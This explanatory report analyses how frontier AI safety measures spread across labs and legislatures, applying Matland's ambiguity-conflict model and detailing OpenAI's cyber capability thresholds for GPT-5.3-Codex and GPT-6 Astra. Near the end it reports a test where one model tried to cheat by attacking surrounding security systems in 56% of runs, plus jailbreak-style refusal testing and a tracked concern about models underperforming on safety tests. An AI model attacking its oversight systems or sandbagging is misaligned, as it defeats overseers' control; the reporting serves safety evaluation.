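# Which AI safety measures regulators and labs adopt, and why some spread faster

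## The safety measures, who adopts them, and what counts as adoption

Frontier AI safety measures are rules and practices that aim to keep frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from causing severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only a handful of companies, "labs" for short, can build these models. Since 2023, labs and governments have adopted some safety measures within months, argued over others for years, and dropped a few. The pace may depend on how ambiguous a measure's goals are and how much conflict there is over them. Testing that idea requires knowing who adopts which measures and what counts as adoption.

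### The adopters

Labs adopt a measure by writing it into company policy or by signing a public commitment. In May 2024, for instance, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments had 20 signatories, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first in the US, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according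 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These three laws are a very small part of state legislation on AI. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts over 1,200 AI-related state bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. The federal government works instead through executive orders and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with the labs. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would create duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification, and would restrict state law for three years.

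The European Union's binding AI Act imposes broad duties on labs that develop the most powerful models. They must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and labs can sign it to show that they comply. Other governments' approaches vary widely. South Korea unveiled an AI Basic Act around January 2025. Britain has an AI Security Institute, but *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, lists the policy that Britain calls its "approach to AI regulation" as containing no legally binding requirements.

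### The measures

A safety framework is a document in which a lab states which severe risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. Its central part is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. Under SB 53, the lab defines its own thresholds, publishes the framework and must then comply with it.

Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority, within a set time, that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused serious harm but did not. Laws differ on the deadline and on how much harm triggers the duty.

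In an independent audit, a body outside the lab checks the lab's safety practices against a stated standard, whereas in a third-party evaluation, outsiders test the model itself. People often use the same term for both, but a lab could pass an audit by doing what it promised in its framework and still have a model that does badly in an evaluation.

Government testing before release means a public body examines a model before customers get it. In the United States, this happens under agreements between CAISI and AI labs. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI recently joined Anthropic and OpenAI in having such agreements.

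Shutdown duties would require a lab to be able to switch a model off completely, including any copies. Labs can also voluntarily promise to pause, meaning they would stop developing a model, or withhold its release, while its safeguards fall short.

The sixth case is SB 53, a law that combines frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Other states have copied it more or less whole, so its spread is worth studying separately from the spread of its parts.

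### Compute thresholds

Most of these rules need a way to identify frontier models, and legislators have mostly used compute thresholds, which apply a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25, a tenth of that.

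A Massachusetts bill gives a sense of how large these numbers are. It defines a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of the minimum size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in about twelve days. The 10^20 figure is a speed, while the other two are totals. CSIS is mistaken in expanding "FLOPs" as floating-point operations per second, because no threshold in these laws depends on how fast the lab trains.

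The tenfold difference between the thresholds affects how many models are covered. By CSIS's count, the data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training computation of notable models, included three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. SB 53 also limits its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while the EU's AI Office can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold.

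Critics of SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, argued that a fixed threshold might in time capture routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature must act for any change to take effect.

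### Paper, practice and enforcement

"Adoption" has at least three senses. A measure is adopted on paper once a lab has promised or signed it, or a legislature has enacted it. It is adopted in practice when there is evidence that labs carry it out. It is enforced when some authority can find out whether a lab complied and act if it did not.

The Seoul commitments show how far the first two can diverge. Counting signatures gives 20 adopters. Project Midas, which tracks how well companies honour the commitments, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse, according to CSIS. These grades are one group's reading of loosely worded promises, and another grader might well score the labs differently. But the signature count doesn't measure performance at all, so it can't show how far safety practice has spread.

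For much the same reason, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* treats adoption status, enforcement and sanctions as separate metrics. It warns that citizens who mistake voluntary guidelines for law will think the rules protecting them are stricter than they are.

Passing a law does not close the gap. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). SB 53 legally binds labs to their own frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger federal rules, but its objection is fair,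 because a penalty deters only if someone can discover the breach. The same limit applies to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A government may also go further in practice than its published rules. According to CSIS, the executive order of June 2026 on access to models before release set up only a voluntary scheme. Yet in August Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." This is a strong claim from an interested party. If it is right, the federal government exercises a control that its published order does not provide for, and anybody who dates adoption by statutes alone would miss it.

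### Nine frameworks compared

The most useful single source for adoption on paper is the CSIS study by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, whose analysis runs to June 2026. They compared nine texts, six of which are state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, Michigan HB 4668 and Massachusetts S.2630. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

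Four obligations appear in all nine texts: to have a safety framework, to publish it (redacted if necessary), to assess a model's risks, and to mitigate them. Security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, appear in every text except Anthropic's, an omission that CSIS find surprising. Whistleblower protection is missing only from the Seoul commitments and New York's RAISE Act, and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2026) also note that California's law includes it while New York's does not. Most of the texts also cover incident reports, record-keeping and regular review of the framework.

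The texts agree less on the remaining measures. Some require an outside audit or evaluation, while others only call for the lab to disclose whether it used one. Only SB 1047 includes a full shutdown duty.

| Text | Status | Framework, publication, risk assessment, mitigation | Security measures | Whistleblower protection | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit or evaluation | Full shutdown duty |
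|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | Required | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 days | Disclose if used | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | 72 hours | Disclose if used | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | Required | No |
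| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer decides | Required | No |
| Massachusetts S.2630 | Pending in June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 days | Disclose if used | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding act | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Required, with exceptions | No |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No | None | No firm duty | No, but a pledge to withhold dangerous models |
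| Anthropic's proposal | Company proposal | Yes | No | Yes | None | No firm duty | No |

SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and S.2630 all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

A "yes" in two rows can refer to quite different duties. The EU texts include harms to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. SB 53 and the bills that follow it cover only catastrophes, which they define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. CSIS concludes that the texts agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern.

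### How much the comparison can bear

The nine texts were not written independently. Illinois used what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template" as California and New York. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (S.2630, 2025) repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word. Counting that template once leaves six texts, and even these involved some of the same people. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another working group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few companies also lobbied nearly everywhere, and CSIS itself attributes the convergence to this overlap. The four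 universal duties are therefore better evidence of what one connected group could agree on than of what many governments separately found necessary.

The nine texts also differ in legal weight. Three are enacted laws, of which only SB 53 is already in force. Two were still pending in June 2026, two are voluntary, one was vetoed and one is a company's proposal. The comparison leaves out a further Massachusetts bill, S.3224, which would require independent evaluators to examine large developers at least once every 120 days. Including it would have made mandatory outside scrutiny look slightly less rare. Government testing, one of the six cases below, is not in the comparison either.

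CSIS also gets a few legal details wrong in the study. It gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets 72 hours. It says SB 53 applies from January 2027, but the correct date is January 2026. It puts SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuned models at 10^25 operations, while a California State Assembly committee analysis puts it at 3 × 10^25. These errors don't change the main pattern, but the first would matter to anyone studying incident reporting, because it groups Illinois with California when its deadline is the same as New York's.

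### What each case records

Each case below records three dates: when somebody first proposed the measure, when a lab first adopted it, and when it first came into force as law. The third date is the day the duty becomes binding, which can be long after the law is signed. For example, Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 and the act takes effect in January 2027, but under the engrossed text the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor don't start until 1 January 2028. A missing date is also evidence of how far a measure has spread.

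Each case also records what legislators or labs removed along the way, because the final text may not show what was disputed. S.2630 reads like a plain copy of SB 53. But it began as S.37, a different bill that would have required a kill switch for the highest-risk models and any spinoffs, according to a summary from the Massachusetts Legislature. The committee's replacement text omits that requirement.

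## How ambiguity and conflict could affect the pace of adoption

Richard Matland, an American policy scholar, argued in 1995 that a policy's ambiguity and the amount of conflict over it shape what happens when officials try to carry it out. Michael Hill and Peter Hupe recount in their textbook *Implementing Public Policy* that another scholar's review had collected so many explanations for how policies are carried out that Matland complained of "three hundred critical variables" and asked for structure.

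The field had also split between top-down researchers, who thought success depended on clear orders and central control, and bottom-up researchers, who gave more weight to the discretion of local staff. Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) offered a way to reconcile them. Top-down researchers tended to study clear policies and bottom-up researchers vague ones, so each group could be right about its own cases.

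### Matland's four types

A policy can be ambiguous about its goals or about the means of reaching them. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) uses Matland's definition of conflict, which arises when several organisations see a policy as relevant to their interests and hold incompatible views of it. They may disagree about the goal, or share the goal but disagree about who should do what to reach it.

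*Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation* (Coleman, Billings and colleagues, 2021) uses "conflict" differently. There, a policy with broad political support can still be high in conflict if its own goals are incompatible. This definition is useful for finding badly designed programmes. Disagreement between organisations is a better measure for explaining why a legislature stalls or a company resists, so "conflict" means such disagreement from here on.

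Combining the two variables gives four types.

*Administrative implementation* is low in both ambiguity and conflict, and the outcome depends on resources. In Matland's example, smallpox eradication, health officials had a clear goal and a vaccine that worked, so they mostly needed money, staff and doses.

*Political implementation* combines a clear policy with high conflict, and power decides. The example is busing, in which American courts ordered school districts to carry children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. People understood the orders perfectly well, and many fought them. (A later review, *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, gives the example as "public transit", which looks like a misreading of "busing".)

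*Experimental implementation* occurs when a policy is highly ambiguous but provokes little conflict. Local conditions determine the outcome, so results vary from place to place. Matland's example is Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. *Walking the tightrope*, a study of Swedish local politicians, puts Sweden's national policy on evidence-based social care in the same category because its goals and means are vague and few people dispute them.

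*Symbolic implementation* combines high ambiguity with high conflict, and the strength of local coalitions decides the outcome. People can fight over a vague policy because it can stand for something they care about long before anyone knows what it requires. The example is the community action agencies of the 1960s, which were meant to involve poor Americans in running anti-poverty programmes. Hill and Hupe regret that Matland says little about this type.

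Ambiguity and conflict are both continuous, and Matland denied that there was a tipping point at which a policy jumps from one type to another. His four types describe the extreme combinations of ambiguity and conflict, and most real policies fall somewhere between them.

### Why clear wording can reopen a dispute

Ambiguity and conflict are linked because vague wording can win agreement. Lawmakers often need votes from groups that want different things, and a text that each group can read in its own way may get them. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, describes policy-makers doing this and leaving out elements that would arouse opposition, even effective ones. Matland did not treat ambiguity simply as bad drafting, because it can help a policy pass.

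When groups agree on a vague text, somebody eventually has to write the definition or set the deadline, and the groups then discover that they had agreed to different things. The long delay in defining an incident under the 2022 cyber reporting law fits this pattern, though slow rulemaking can have more ordinary causes.

Ambiguity can also create conflict. *Strategies for Dealing with Policy Ambiguities* (2023), which draws on practitioner interviews and programme evaluations, reports that unclear policies lead to conflict and confusion about their purpose. A measure can therefore change type over time, and a lack of open conflict over a vague measure is weak evidence that people agree about it.

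*Policy integration, policy coherence, and whole-of-government approaches*, a review of advice to policy-makers, notes that reformers can use ambiguity to rally support for an initial change but then struggle to turn that change into lasting practice. If this holds for AI, the safety measures that labs and governments adopt fastest may change their practices least.

### How companies answer unclear law

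Matland had public agencies in mind. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied private employers, whose position is closer to that of the labs. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what compliance meant.

According to *Organizations and Law*, by the podcast Talking About Organizations (2024), her 1992 article named three features of a law that put companies in this position: ambiguity, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement. Companies responded with visible structures, such as a new office, a new post or a grievance procedure. When one company's structure survived a legal challenge, others were likely to copy it. In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors added that judges could come to accept a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had made a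 reasonable effort, whether or not it reduced discrimination, so that companies helped to decide what the law required of them.

Structures of this kind can spread widely. In an earlier article, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman tracked personnel practices at 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which models how long it takes for something to happen. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that this encouraged organisations to adopt due-process procedures. There are too few frontier labs to study the spread of AI safety measures this way, though the method would otherwise suit the question.

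Edelman's later book, *Working Law* (2016), describes the United States as a "symbolic civil rights society", with the trappings of civil rights and little more. The theory doesn't imply that every new office exists only for show. Some judges held employers liable despite their grievance procedures, and a compliance department may hire people who want the law to work. Edelman also uses "symbolic" more broadly than Matland, whose model defines symbolic policies as contested. Edelman's sense includes an office that a company sets up for show without anyone objecting.

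### Two meanings of "safety"

The term "AI safety" is ambiguous about goals. Some people use it to mean protection from harms that are already happening, such as a hiring algorithm that discriminates against women, while others mean preventing catastrophes that more capable systems might cause.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety problems, while California's SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that different communities can cooperate around it without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI used the word to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity.

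Cooperation of this sort doesn't remove the disagreement. Catastrophic risk dominated the agenda at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris raised the question of whose safety the governments had come to discuss by asking whether explicit deepfakes are not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tries to measure the split between AI ethics and AI safety research. It compares 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers drawn from an earlier review and a list of labs and researchers. The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers tried to anticipate risks from new capabilities. Some of this contrast was to be expected, since the papers were sorted by source. It is more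 informative that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A duty to publish information should therefore meet less resistance than a duty that favours one group's idea of harm.

A statute can define a disputed term for its own purposes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe numerically, so a compliance officer in California doesn't have to decide what the word means. Researchers therefore have to score ambiguity for each text separately. A score for "AI safety" as a whole would always be high, so it couldn't explain why some measures spread faster than others.

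### From carrying out a policy to spreading it

Matland's model of implementation starts too late to explain adoption. In *The Policy Implementation Process*, Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) place the start of implementation after a legislature has passed a law and committed the funds. Diffusion, the spread of a measure from one adopter to others, concerns earlier decisions. Connecting implementation to diffusion requires asking how ambiguity and conflict look to someone still deciding whether to adopt a measure.

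Everett Rogers, who popularised the study of diffusion with his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, listed five attributes that potential adopters weigh:

- relative advantage, or how much better the innovation is than what it replaces;
- compatibility with the adopter's existing values and habits;
- complexity, which slows adoption;
- trialability, or whether one can test it on a small scale first;
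- observability, or whether others can see the results.

In *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (2011), Todd Makse and Craig Volden applied the list to criminal justice policies in the American states and found that such attributes helped explain why some spread faster than others.

Ambiguity increases a measure's compatibility and trialability, because a lab can fit a vague measure to what it already does and try it at little expense. It reduces observability, because a legislator in another state can't easily tell what the first adopter has done. Conflict is mostly a dispute about relative advantage, since a measure that benefits the public may be purely a cost to the company that has to carry it out.

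The study by Garashi and colleagues gives this mapping some support. They interviewed 56 people about systems for monitoring the side effects of medicines in three Arab countries. Conflict was lower where the policy matched international standards and local capabilities, which amounts to compatibility. Jordan had also introduced its policy in steps, which made it easier to try.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), a study of smoking restrictions in 675 American cities, distinguishes four ways a policy spreads from one government to another. In learning, a government looks at whether the policy worked elsewhere. In competition, it considers whether the policy would lose it business to its neighbours or gain it business from them. In imitation, it copies another government because of who that government is, without waiting for results. In coercion, a more powerful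 government pushes it to act or forbids it from acting.

Ambiguity should weaken learning, because a measure that takes a different form at every adopter produces no clear result to learn from. It should affect imitation less, since anyone can copy a heading or a statutory text without knowing what it does. Competition should have the most effect where conflict is over cost. Coercion needs fairly clear requirements, because an authority must recognise a breach before it can punish it.

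### Predictions for each type

Speed here means the time from a measure's first proposal to its adoption on paper, and depth means how fully adopters carry it out. The two need separate predictions because they can diverge even in simple cases. When Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn in the 1930s, a classic case in diffusion research, most planted it on only part of their land in the first years.

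No published study appears to have applied Matland's model to frontier AI safety measures, and Matland did not make the predictions in the table. Some critics would also object to using the model for prediction. Coleman and colleagues report the objection that it neither explains why implementation occurs nor predicts how implementers will behave.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides | Predicted speed | Predicted depth |
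|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Fast, with delays mainly from lack of staff or money | Similar at every adopter, and close to the text |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Slow, with sudden moves when the balance of power changes | Close to the text where an authority can impose penalties, little elsewhere |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions | Fast | Very uneven from one adopter to the next |
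| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions | Patchy: early where supporters are strong, never in some places | Mostly visible structures, with real change where a strong coalition insists |

Measures of the political type are predicted to be adopted in depth once they pass, despite bitter opposition. Their text is clear, so officials can see who is breaking the rules, and a penalty lets them act against those who do. Without a penalty, opponents can carry on as before.

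The National Health Service's Vanguard programme in England is a partial precedent for the experimental type. It paid local pilot sites to develop new models of care, which it deliberately left loosely defined. Sites signed up readily, though Coleman and colleagues note that the extra money was a major attraction. National officials also wanted standard products that the rest of the country could copy quickly, but Coleman and colleagues doubt that a programme built on local variation could supply them.

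The gap between speed and depth can be seen more directly in the countries that Garashi and colleagues compared. Jordan, Oman and Kuwait had all adopted the same regional guideline on monitoring medicines, but Kuwait had the most ambiguity and the least developed system. At most, this suggests that ambiguity held Kuwait back, because Kuwait also started last, in 2008, compared with 2001 in Jordan and 1992 in Oman. The older systems may have clearer rules because they have had more practice.

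The prediction about speed for the political type would be wrong if most labs or states adopted a clear measure within a year while the companies it bound were still fighting it. The prediction about depth for the experimental type would be wrong if every lab carried out a vague measure in much the same way without outside pressure. The symbolic type is the hardest to test because many outcomes could count as "patchy". A fair test would require identifying the strong coalitions before looking at who adopted the measure.

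### A rule for scoring a measure

Hill and Hupe ask how easy it is to label policies by ambiguity and conflict, as Matland does. A rough rule makes the labeling easier and lets two readers see where they disagree.

A measure scores high on ambiguity if two competent compliance officers, reading the same text in good faith, could disagree about what it requires in a way that would change what the lab has to do. They could disagree about goals as well as means. For example, they might agree that the law requires a report but differ on which harms it should cover.

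Competent people do interpret the same policy differently. *Out of sync*, which drew on interviews with 45 people involved in carrying out a hospital funding reform in Ontario, found that they understood the reform differently. How clear a policy seems also depends on who is reading it. In Kuwait, every member of the national monitoring centre called the policy clear, while many of the company staff who had to follow it did not. The people who must comply are the better judges of clarity, although they may have reasons to exaggerate their confusion.

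Evidence of conflict over a measure can be opposition, a veto or a deleted clause in the record. Almost every bill draws some opposition, so it should count only if it comes from an organisation that the measure would bind or from someone with the power to block it. The opposition must also concern the measure itself, because a governor who vetoes a bill with ten duties may object to only some of them. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, and both bills required labs to have safety frameworks, so the veto is poor evidence of conflict over frameworks.

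Suppose a bill requires every frontier lab to staff an emergency telephone line at all hours and to give the number to the state's emergency office by 1 March. Two compliance officers would read this requirement the same way, so its ambiguity score is low. If the hearing record shows two labs in favour and nobody against, its conflict score is low too. Low scores on both make the measure administrative, and other states should copy it quickly. Labs should comply in much the same way everywhere, with a few late because they had trouble hiring night staff.

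If the bill instead asked only for "appropriate emergency readiness", one officer might think a telephone line is enough, while the other might budget for a response team and two drills a year. The measure would then be experimental, because ambiguity is high and there is still no opposition. It should spread just as fast. Some labs will run drills, and others will appoint a head of emergency readiness and publish a policy, much as Edelman would expect.

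A third version restores the telephone line and also requires the lab to hand over its records of a suspected attacker's use of the model within one hour of a call from the emergency office. The text is clear again, but before the vote, labs object in writing to the cost, and privacy groups object in writing to handing over records without a judge's approval. This conflict makes the measure political. Its supporters should expect to wait years, but once they win, an official can test compliance by calling the line.

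If the sponsor then tries to calm the dispute by changing "within one hour" to "in a timely manner" and dropping the list of records, the measure moves towards the symbolic type. The objections are still on file, but each side can now claim that the text supports it, and what a lab does will depend on who has more influence in that state.

### Scoring conflict before the outcome

A veto is a sign of conflict, but it is also a failure to adopt. It is therefore circular to score a measure as high in conflict because a governor vetoed it, and then use the conflict to explain the veto. The same problem arises when a measure is called uncontroversial because it passed quickly. If measures are scored this way, no evidence could show that the theory is wrong.

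The evidence for a conflict or ambiguity score has to be older than the decision that the score is meant to explain. The veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 can count as evidence of conflict when explaining what California did in 2025, or what other states did later. Explaining the veto itself requires letters, testimony and public statements from before the governor decided. Similarly, a deleted clause can help predict what happens to the next bill, but it can't be used to explain why the clause was deleted. Ambiguity also has to be scored from earlier evidence, because a text can be unclear at first even if everyone later complies with it in the same way.

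Contested measures attract reporters and leave long records, while quiet ones may leave almost none, so a short search will tend to find public fights and miss other conflicts. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) reduced this bias in *The Structure of Policy Conflict* by randomly sampling 98 issues before the US federal government and interviewing 315 advocates and officials about them. Six hand-picked AI measures are not a random sample, but one can at least search the committee files of the quiet measures as thoroughly as those of the famous ones.

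## Safety frameworks with capability thresholds

A lab that publishes a safety framework promises that if one of its models proves able to do a particular dangerous thing, the lab will put particular protections in place before going further. Policy researchers call this an if-then commitment. People who disagree about how dangerous future models will be can still agree on what a lab should do if the danger appears. This may be one reason all nine texts that CSIS compared include a framework.

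### From a named danger to a release decision

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to follow step by step because the company has applied both levels of its cyberattack threshold and published its reasons each time.

The first step is to choose which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a December 2023 document, sets five conditions for tracking a capability. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities meet these conditions: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks,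 and speeding up AI research itself. Some other worrying abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests, are on a separate list for further research.

The second step is to set thresholds. OpenAI uses two, "High" for models that significantly increase an existing risk and "Critical" for models that create an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without a human. A few thresholds include numbers. For example, a model can reach Critical in AI research by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

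Next, the lab tests the model. It can't directly measure how much a model would help terrorists build weapons, so it infers this from substitutes such as quizzes, laboratory troubleshooting problems and hacking exercises. It must also draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses a question may look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore counts a refusal as a success on the task when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

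The test results determine which safeguards apply. A model rated High needs security controls during development, and if the rating is for biology or cyberattacks, it also needs protection against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

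A group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use and judges whether they are good enough. The company's top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also consults outside experts, but they don't have a vote.

### "High": GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company launched that it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. A model meets that definition if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them.

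OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each matched to a skill that the company had found in serious past cyberattacks:

- In capture-the-flag exercises, the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable machine to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- In CVE-Bench, the model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications. The new model scored 90%, against 87% for its predecessor.
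- In the Cyber Range, the model carries out a complete attack on a simulated network. The new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8. One success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

Most of the visible change was in the third test. OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and stop the attack. The company applied the High label because it could no longer rule out that level of capability.

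Irregular, an outside security company, got less dramatic results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one demanding set of multi-stage attacks, and it scored 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, below its predecessor's 75%. Someone who gave these results more weight could reasonably have rated the model below High, so the rating depends on OpenAI's policy for doubtful cases as much as on measured capability.

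OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored conversations for signs of hacking. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, says that suspicious requests were rerouted to an older, less capable model, GPT-5.2, and that people doing legitimate security work could regain full access by verifying their identity. The company expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, so most customers would hardly have noticed the change. A month later, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

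### "Critical": GPT-6 Astra

A model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

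On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It tightened internal security and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the definition, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that broke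 out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

The label led to far more changes than the High label had. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the released model does defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, but won't create exploits.

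| | High: GPT-5.3-Codex | Critical: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's finding | Could not rule out High | Meets Critical |
| Cyber functions for ordinary users | On by default for anyone logged in, with monitoring | Defensive tasks only |
| Advanced cyber work | Open to frequent users who verify their identity | Open to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow |
| Response to suspicious activity | Sends the request to an older model | Can pause or stop the task |
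| Controls inside the company | Security controls at the High standard; critics disputed whether more were due | Isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all work with tools, and alignment tests before internal use |

These controls cost money. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI now requires its most capable training runs to use a new form of monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computation needed. The expense suggests that OpenAI wants to do more than look careful, since it could have done that with a less expensive measure.

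It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI reports that in a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But OpenAI cautioned in a 9 September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

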